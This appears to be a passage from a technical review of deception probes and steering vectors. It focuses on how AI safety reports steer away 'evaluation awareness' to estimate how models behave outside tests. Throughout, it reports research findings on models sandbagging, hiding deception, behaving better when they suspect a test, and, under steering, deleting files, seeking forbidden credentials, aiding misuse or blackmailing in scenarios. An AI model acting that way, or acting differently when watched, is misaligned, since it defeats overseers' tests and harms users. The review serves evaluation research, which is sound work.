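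A probe's result also depends on which tokens it reads. A follow-up by the same forum author, *a deception probe result changed*, replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer. The replacement raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when separate probes were trained and tested on only the last four tokens. The test covered one small model and one replacement sentence, but it shows that an AUROC is weak evidence of how a model represents deception unless the researchers also state which tokens they averaged.

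Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that would generalize to new kinds of deception. They trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They also reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the training examples varied most, and tried probes that used only a few of those directions.

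| Linear probe | Hiding insider trading in a report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With the right 15 or so directions, probes whose weights came only from role-play did almost as well as those trained on the test domain. The role-play data therefore contained a usable signal, along with stronger cues that applied only to role-play. The third row needs labels from the new domain, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method. For the second row, a language model read examples from the role-play data and judged which directions described something general. This selection closed 78% of the gap between the first and third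 rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

Replacing the probe with a whole language model doesn't solve the problem either. A team writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lies, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of training. These detectors could combine information nonlinearly, yet they still learned features that did not generalize to new types of lies.

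### Telltale words and formats

A more direct test is to remove the cues that a probe might rely on. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes that had detected malicious requests with a perfect AUROC of 1.0, and removed the words that best predicted the label. The AUROC fell below 0.10 across several models. Probes with no useful information left would have scored about 0.5. A score near zero means that they usually ranked the edited malicious requests below the harmless ones, so the remaining cues were misleading.

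Formats can mislead probes in the same way. Several studies had reported that models represent whether they are being tested, based on probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied a prompt's purpose and format independently, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a related error in probes that read representations of a model's written answers. These probes had learned to identify which model wrote an answer, so they caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

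Some probes don't depend on surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict what kind of capability a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer. The probes were right about the misleading aspect 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for stronger classifiers that used only the text. The wording alone therefore can't easily explain the probes' accuracy, though a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

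*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) is the fullest test of how text style affects probes, covering Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. The paper rejects the idea that one direction encodes deception, because a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

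This result is a failure to isolate deception in one component, not a failure of linear probes. A probe that adds up its readings along five directions with fixed weights still computes one weighted sum of the activation's entries, and those weights define a single direction. Nonlinearity would matter only if the effect of one reading had to depend on another.

The paper also found that training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. It concludes that narrow training data, not the probes' design, caused the failure. Developers can easily vary style by rewriting the same examples, but collecting every relevant kind of deception is much harder. The Liars' Bench results also suggest that mixing several kinds may not help. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests of logistic regression, training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations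 together was not the best option on any of the four test sets.

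## Steering vectors: changing behaviour by adding a direction

The difference of class means can be used as a steering vector as well as a probe. Steering adds this vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the steps:

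1. Write questions with two possible answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and label them A and B at random.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once followed by each answer's letter, and record the activation at that letter in one chosen layer.
3. Average the differences over all questions: v = average of (a₊ − a₋), where a₊ is the activation for the answer with the trait and a₋ the activation for the other.
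4. On a new prompt, add a multiple of the vector to the activation h in the same layer: h → h + λv.

λ sets the steering strength, and a negative λ should suppress the trait. Averaging the differences between pairs keeps what those differences have in common. For example, (3, 2) and (3, −2) average to (3, 0). Random labels are meant to keep the difference between the labels "A" and "B" out of the vector.

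Tan and colleagues measured the model's score for the trait answer minus its score for the other answer. This difference equals the log-odds of choosing the trait answer over the other, so the effect of steering is the change in those log-odds.

### Four predictions

Suppose the log-odds are a linear function of the activation plus a constant, g·h + c for some list of weights g. The effect of steering is then

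g·(h + λv) + c − (g·h + c) = λ·(g·v)

Four predictions follow:

- Doubling λ doubles the effect.
- Reversing the sign of λ reverses the effect.
- The effect is the same on every input, because h drops out.
- Adding two vectors v and w has the effect g·v + g·w, the sum of their separate effects.

The layers above the steered one are not linear, as Hewitt stresses in a note on the residual stream. But any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance, so a small enough vector should satisfy the predictions about strength, sign and combination on any single input. Its effect could still vary between inputs, because g can vary between them. And a vector large enough to change a model's answers may be too large for the approximation to hold.

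### Strength and sign

Normalisation alone is enough to break proportionality. Take the activation (10, 0), add λ times (0, 10), and rescale the sum to length 1:

| λ | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Increasing λ from 0 to 1 raises the second coordinate by 0.71, while increasing it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.08. The first coordinate shrinks as λ grows, so the next layer receives less of the rest of the original activation.

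Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at 14 strengths. Stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the user's instruction with every method they tried. In later layers, the concept became more prominent as strength increased, but in earlier layers it peaked and then declined.

Normalisation can also make adding a vector change the activation by a different amount than subtracting it. If the activation is (10, 5), its second coordinate is 0.45 after scaling to unit length. Adding (0, 10) before scaling raises this to 0.83, an increase of 0.38, while subtracting the same vector lowers it by 0.89, because the activation already pointed partly in the vector's direction.

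The usual summary of a steering experiment can't reveal such an asymmetry. Tan and colleagues averaged the log-odds at each of seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and used the slope of the best-fitting line to measure steerability. Suppose subtracting a vector lowers the log-odds by 2 per unit of λ, and adding it has no effect. The fitted slope is 1, the same as for a vector that shifts the log-odds by 1 per unit in both directions. A developer who plans to use only one sign therefore needs results for that sign alone.

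### Consistency across inputs

The prediction that a vector has the same effect on every input fails most clearly. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. The effects varied widely within every dataset, and in several, the vector moved the model away from the intended trait on almost half of the inputs.

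Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the trait answer was B, and others when it was A, although the training data contained both equally often. Balancing the data keeps the letter out of the average difference, but the vector's effect can still depend on the letter. For example, a vector might raise the log-odds by 3 when the trait answer is B and lower them by 1 when it is A. Its average effect is then 1, which describes neither case. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These two factors explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

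Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction to show or avoid the trait. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of prompts. This is a limitation for a method meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B with λ = 1. On average, the vectors raised the log-odds of the trait answer by 1.30, multiplying the odds by about 3.7, but they lowered the log-odds on about a third of the inputs. This share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also produce 50%.

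Other methods have similar problems. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the results varied substantially. One of the three adds "function vectors" to activations.

### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Each question provides one difference, a₊ − a₋, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average represents them well if they all point the same way, so the researchers measured the cosine between each difference and the steering vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The mean cosine was 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and fell steadily to 0.19 for the six least steerable. They used 250 pairs, and the same number of random directions would give a mean cosine of about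 0.06.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer thesis on the same behaviours, reports statistically significant rank correlations between this agreement and both the average effect and the share of inputs pushed the wrong way. Steering also succeeded more often when the activations for the two answers separated clearly along the steering vector. Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for many behaviours.

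Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of the steering vector. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. With λ fixed at 1, the least steerable behaviours received a weaker push. A larger λ could make up for the shorter vector, but it wouldn't correct the inputs that moved the wrong way.

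Braun's experiments with seven ways of producing the training activations also suggest that agreement between the differences is not enough to make steering work. One method replaced the answer letter with an instruction to show or avoid the trait. With the instruction, the differences agreed much more closely, and ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. But the average effect was smaller than with answer letters (0.91 against 1.30), and the share of inputs pushed the wrong way fell only from 33% to 29%. A shared instruction adds the same change to every pair, which increases agreement whether or not that change represents the trait.

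The seven methods produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. All seven methods steered behaviour as intended on average, and they tended to succeed on the same behaviours. If each behaviour had a single direction that every method was estimating, the vectors should have been much more alike.

### Adding several vectors

A developer who wants a model to be both concise and cautious could add the vectors for both traits. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles, the vectors' lengths and their directions. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the longest of five trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate an unweighted sum. In a middle layer of the same model, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.45 (117 degrees), while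 those for a casual and an empathetic tone were partly aligned, with a cosine of 0.46 (63 degrees).

If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of −0.45, their sum extends only 0.55 along each, so each trait gets about half the intended push. With a cosine of 0.46, each gets 1.46 times the intended push.

Such cancellation is consistent with additivity. Suppose the concise vector alone raises a conciseness score by 3 points, and the expert vector alone lowers it by 1. If both together raise it by 2, the effects add exactly, even though the answer is less concise than the developer wanted. The vectors interact if the combined change differs from 2. To measure an interaction, researchers have to score every trait under each vector alone, including traits the vector was not meant to change.

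ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces addition with a rotation. It finds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen traits. At each token, it measures the activation's component along each trait's direction, ignores traits whose component is already positive, and gives the others more weight the more negative their component is. It then rotates only the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the weighted combination of the remaining traits' directions, keeping its length the same. An optional step adds a small push to traits that the rotation barely affects.

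Ghasemi and colleagues tested five conversational tones and five personality traits, among them deception, humour and sycophancy. A language model scored each response from 0 to 10 on every trait it was supposed to show. Averaged over three models, the gains per trait over the unsteered model were:

| Steered at once | Tones, plain addition | Tones, ORBIT | Personality, plain addition | Personality, ORBIT |
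|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.22 | 2.51 | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| Two | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.91 |
| Three | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

Plain addition loses most of its effect when it has to change several traits. ORBIT also loses most of its effect when the traits are tones, and with three tones plain addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT on two of the three models. Some tones may be hard to combine in one answer, whatever the method. ORBIT spread its gains more evenly, though. On a measure that is positive only if every chosen trait improves, ORBIT scored above zero for three tones on all three models, while plain addition scored below zero on all three.

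The personality results favour ORBIT much more strongly, but ORBIT was already well ahead with a single trait, when there was nothing to combine. ORBIT intervenes in every layer, while plain addition can be applied to only a few layers before the text becomes incoherent. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that this explains ORBIT's advantage on resistant traits. The comparison therefore shows that the method as a whole works better, but not how much of the gain comes from avoiding addition.

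### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that unreliable steering results from geometry and that better vectors can't fully fix it. The paper keeps the idea that each concept has a fixed direction, but drops the requirement that the directions of independent concepts be perpendicular.

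Their example has three concepts that can vary independently, like the signs of three coordinates. The concepts can have mutually perpendicular directions in three dimensions but not in two, where at most two directions can be perpendicular. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, moving the activation 1 unit along one also moves it −0.5 units along each of the other two.

The hypothesis describes what happens around a single prompt. Its central axis runs from the prompt's activation to the activation of a fluent output that expresses the desired concept. The difference between these two activations is a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Since the contributions add up to a vector along the axis, their perpendicular parts must cancel.

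A steering vector estimated from other prompts will usually deviate from the axis. Gao and colleagues represent the important part of this deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis, which gives the cylinder. In some sectors of the plane, the deviation favours the target concept, so the concept appears at a lower steering strength. In others, competing concepts dominate and delay or suppress it.

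According to the theory, researchers can estimate the size of the deviation but can't tell which sector it falls in, because a space with more concepts than dimensions allows several explanations of the same difference. In the two-dimensional example, the three directions sum to zero, so one unit of the first concept gives the same vector as minus one unit of each of the other two, and someone who sees only the vector can't know which combination produced it.

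Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. The hypothesis predicts both results, but so does the simpler explanation that removing the perpendicular part shortens the vector. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the axis would keep only 30% of its length once the whole perpendicular part was removed, and a shorter vector should have less effect on both the concept and coherence.

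In another experiment, they checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was close to zero (−0.034). This is consistent with the claim that the axis doesn't determine the sector, but another strong influence on the required strength could also hide a relationship.

The example with three concepts shows that some overlap is unavoidable, but the overlap can be small because a model's many dimensions allow for nearly perpendicular directions. Overlap alone can't explain why the same vector raises a trait on one input and lowers it on another. If the output were linear in the activation, overlapping concepts would cause the same side effects on every input. The variation that Tan and colleagues measured requires later layers to respond to the same vector differently depending on the input.

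### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to try to identify the concepts and layers for which a vector will succeed. The logit lens applies the model's final readout to a given layer, and the measure is the share of prompts for which this already ranks the right answer first. It needs no training, but it does need prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".

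Billa tested 24 pairs of answer classes on five models and compared each concept's highest score in any layer with the largest increase that steering produced in the probability of the target word. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation is expected, because concepts that score zero in every layer hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation remained between 0.84 and 0.93 on three models but was only about 0.5 on the other two.

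A more flexible probe, a small neural network that corrects the activation before the readout, helps to separate three situations:

| Small network finds the answer | Final readout finds the answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works |
| Yes | No | A difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference of means works |

The second row shows why an accurate probe can be a poor guide to where steering will work. Billa trained logistic regression probes that were more than 93% accurate in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. In the same model, a vector meant to replace London with Paris had no effect in the middle layer, where the readout score was zero. In layer 22 of 26, the same vector made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

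Choosing the layer with the highest score gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five types of question. For geography, the highest score was at layer 25, but layer 22 worked best, and steering at layer 25 lost almost all of the effect. The measure also failed on a gender concept that scored 0.50, where steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a lack of room for improvement, because the probability started at about 0.4. But it could still have risen by up to 0.6, and the change is also tiny in log-odds, at about 0.05.

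These results mostly concern the choice of a single next word, where alignment with the final readout should matter most. They don't show that late layers are best for broader traits. In Billa's demonstration, a vector for refusing requests worked in the middle layer of a small Llama model, and Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best for personality traits in Llama 2.

### Comparison with prompting

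Even a reliable steering vector is useful only if it does something better than a simple instruction can. Wu and colleagues compared steering vectors with instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text.

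| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was among the best detectors, but when used for steering it scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. The linear probe detected concepts equally well and steered even worse. We would expect this if detecting a concept and changing it require different vectors.

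During steering, researchers add the trained vector, which Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1, to the activations as a fixed vector, just like the difference of means. The two vectors differ only in how they are found, since ReFT-r1 is trained partly to make example responses with the concept more likely. ReFT-r1 closed 46% of the gap between the difference of means and prompting. In the earlier of two layers of the smaller Gemma model, it nearly matched prompting, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. Much of the weakness of the difference of means therefore comes from the choice of vector, which counts against Braun's view that the additive form is the main obstacle. On the larger model, however, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63.

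The concepts in this benchmark somewhat favour prompting. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. These labels tend to describe particular words more than abstract traits, and a model can easily mention a topic when asked. The benchmark also doesn't test whether steering still works when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, which Wu and colleagues mention as a known weakness of prompting.

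### Steering vectors and concept features

Successful steering could suggest that the vector represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Shukla tested this with 950 concepts, most of them from the same benchmark. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down the vectors from four steering methods, in five layers of Gemma 2 2B, into features. If a vector represents a concept, the feature for that concept should be among the vector's largest components.

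The right feature appeared among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations resembled some features, but these mostly concerned formatting and syntax. Vectors found by training had the largest effects on behaviour, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' results. However, they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

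A developer therefore can't infer from a change in behaviour that a vector isolates the intended concept. The vector may produce the change in another way, for example by making a certain style of answer more likely. But the mismatch could also come from the autoencoder, whose features may be the wrong directions or have inaccurate labels. When Wu and colleagues used the autoencoder's features for steering, the features scored only 0.165, so they are a doubtful standard for judging how the model represents a concept.

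## What safety reports conclude from steering experiments

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, or verbalised evaluation awareness when the model mentions it in its output. Some safety reports use steering to estimate how much this awareness affects test results. A developer finds a direction for "this is a test", subtracts it while the model runs, and measures the rate of bad behaviour again. The developer then uses the new rate as an estimate of the rate outside tests.

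### What the inference requires

The reasoning treats an activation as a sum:

activation in a test = activation in the same situation outside a test + a·v

Here v is the direction and a is the strength of the belief. Steering subtracts λv. The estimate is sound only if four conditions hold:

- The direction captures the belief that a test is under way, and not a related idea such as fiction.
- The subtraction removes the belief, which requires λ to equal a.
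- Nothing else that affects behaviour changes, such as the model's ability to reason.
- The effect is the same across scenarios, so that results from the tested ones carry over to real use.

Developers usually apply the same steering strength, λ, to every prompt and token, although the strength of the belief in the activation, a, probably varies. If a is 2 in a contrived scenario and 0.5 in a plausible one, a λ of 1 removes only half of the belief in the contrived scenario. In the plausible one, it pushes the value past zero to −0.5, a state that ordinary use may never produce.

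### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In experiments for Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers subtracted 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations for paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The main test used honeypots, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

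| Test | Verbalised awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

All 14 vectors reduced verbalised awareness on the honeypots, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and some did not change it. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

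As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features. These reduced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, which counts against the idea that any strong steering causes bad behaviour. The controls had the same length as the other autoencoder features but did not match the four contrastive vectors, whose lengths varied. With only ten controls, the most harmful of the 24 vectors would be one of the 14 test vectors 58% of the time even if test vectors were no more harmful than controls. Stronger evidence is that several test vectors produced misaligned actions and none of the controls did.

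Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. Noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that it was hiding bad intentions. The researchers could not rule out that their vectors combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but they thought this unlikely because the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct.

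One transcript illustrates the third condition. With a vector for testing subtracted, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The researchers suggest that steering may have made it take every available action without reflection, or somewhat impaired its reasoning. In either case, the result might be weak evidence of how an unsteered model would behave when it believes a situation is real.

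They also looked for the same relationship without steering, in 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four autoencoder features distinguished misaligned from aligned ones better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore seem to play a small part in natural behaviour.

### Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only contrastive vectors and took them from every layer. Some came from prompts written for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025). The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation's length in the middle layer, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's text abnormal. Since the residual stream is a running sum, subtractions in successive layers accumulate, and their total can exceed a tenth of that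 length. The controls were vectors from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

In automated audits, where another model sets up situations and plays the user, one of the four test vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate was higher than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5's but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The other test vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate scenarios about research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, and blackmail, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero with every vector, even where verbalised awareness fell sharply.

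The increase in the audits was largest for cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic infers that Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than in its tests, but also gives an explanation that would undermine this inference. The model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. A real request for dangerous help could then trigger the same suspicion, and steering would remove a safeguard that works in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very hard to test. For example, a developer could check whether the test direction is as active on genuine misuse attempts as on simulated ones.

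Unspoken awareness would bias the estimate the other way. To measure it in the blackmail scenario, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated verbalised awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. Some of this remaining awareness could still have been restraining the model.

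That measurement is hard to interpret because it counted a transcript as aware if the oracle's description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts with no awareness. The measurement can also understate a large reduction. If the share of tokens that suggest a test fell from 10% to 3%, the share of flagged transcripts would fall only from 99% to 78%.

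### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic repeated the audits on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. All three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

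The researchers also compared the audits with real use. They found evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they found it in only seven. This gap supports the concern that tests and real use differ. But they caution that the rate may be higher in real situations with more at stake, which many of the audits simulate.

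They also built a probe for test awareness from the mean difference between contrasting prompts. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions of activations, so at least one of the two methods must measure the belief poorly. This casts some doubt on the first condition.

Evaluation awareness has remained common in newer models. Anthropic describes the rate as significant in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and notes that the model does not always verbalise its awareness. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalises this awareness significantly more than earlier models. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because it was more uncertain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

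### More than one kind of awareness

Subtracting one vector also assumes that evaluation awareness is a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions and reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3 32B, compliance rates were 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind of reasoning than with the second, under every steering condition.

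Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests when it suspects no test, 60% when it suspects a test of ability, and 20% when it suspects a test of safety. If the two suspicions are equally common, removing both leaves the average at 40%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that suspecting a test doesn't matter, although each suspicion changes compliance by 20 points.

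Experiments on other models also contradict the assumption that steering has a constant effect. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering towards test awareness made models carry out more harmful hypothetical tasks, the opposite of what developers usually fear. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts contrasting an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly less so in one about blackmail.

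Steering with a vector for another concept can also change evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS 20B about as much as features related to scheming. A direction can also detect tests without tracking the behaviour that worries developers. The forum post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that a direction in Llama 3.1 8B detected test framing with an AUROC of about 0.81 but, as the title indicates, did not detect sabotage.

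### Unrelated vectors in GLM-5

The most direct challenge to these experiments concerns their controls. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. According to Gala Smith's AI-generated news article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team steered all layers at once and ran mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

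One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or top shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from the prompts of Hua and colleagues. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the situation was a test. The article gives no rates, so the size of either effect is unclear.

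Even in a perfectly linear model, an unrelated vector can affect the behaviour unless it is exactly perpendicular to g, the list of weights that determines the behaviour. A vector made by subtracting the activations for two sentences about a book also includes everything else that differs between those activations, and some of that may matter to later layers.

The type of control makes a large difference. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved behaviour scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That was a small check with one random seed, but a small effect is also expected in theory, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular g. Differences between real sentences, however, lie in directions along which activations vary. A test vector that has more effect than random noise may therefore still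 have no more effect than a vector made from an unrelated sentence, such as one about a bookshelf.

Averaging the control vectors' effects can hide large changes in behavior. If the blackmail rate is normally 30%, and two controls change it to 10% and 50%, their average is still 30%, so they appear to have no effect. A developer needs to compare the test vector's effect with the spread of the controls' effects.

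The GLM-5 result doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant. The book vector changed how often the model mentioned a test, so it may have influenced blackmail by changing the model's belief that it was being tested. In that case the vector was a bad control, but its effect would fit the theory that awareness restrains the model. Other results fit that theory less well, because a single vector could reduce verbalised awareness and also reduce blackmail among responses that didn't mention a test, and some effects changed direction as steering became stronger.

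The UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing, but advises caution about safety claims based on them. The neutral pairs in the Opus 4.6 audits had little effect, so the problem may be smaller in Claude models. But researchers who test only a few controls could easily miss those with large effects.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

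Anthropic also used steering to explain why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. The researchers collected examples from internal coding sessions, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and let the model continue under different steering vectors. These included emotion vectors, which they built from activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion.

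| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

The researchers had not expected the effect of the positive emotion vectors. They suspect that these vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it consider the risks first.

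The researchers describe no control vectors for this experiment, though it needs them as much as the tests of awareness do. They tried a large panel of vectors and reported the groups with reliable effects, so some selection is likely. They also measured each effect as the difference between adding and subtracting a vector. Like the fitted slopes in Tan and colleagues' experiments, this difference can't show whether adding and subtracting both had an effect or only one did.

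Evidence from unsteered transcripts partly makes up for this. Before destructive actions, activity was higher along the positive emotion vectors and lower along the other two groups than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. An arbitrary vector could change behaviour when added, but it would be unlikely to show the matching pattern in unsteered activations too. Agreement across whole groups of related vectors also helps, but it doesn't establish that the vectors represent emotions, since the "relaxed" vector might just make hesitation less likely.

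A developer who tests a feature at only one steering strength could conclude that it promotes bad behaviour, prevents it, or has no effect, depending on the strength chosen. In one session, the model had searched for login credentials that it was not supposed to use, and the researchers steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature reduced the search because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the search, because the model identified the danger and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour, while adding more led mostly to refusals.

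### Controls that would support the inference

A test vector's effect should be larger than the effects of many control vectors. A test vector that was no different from the controls would still have the largest effect 1 time in 11 with ten controls, and 1 time in 100 with 99. Reporting only the most harmful of several test vectors makes a false result more likely, so it should be compared with controls selected the same way, each the most harmful of an equally large set.

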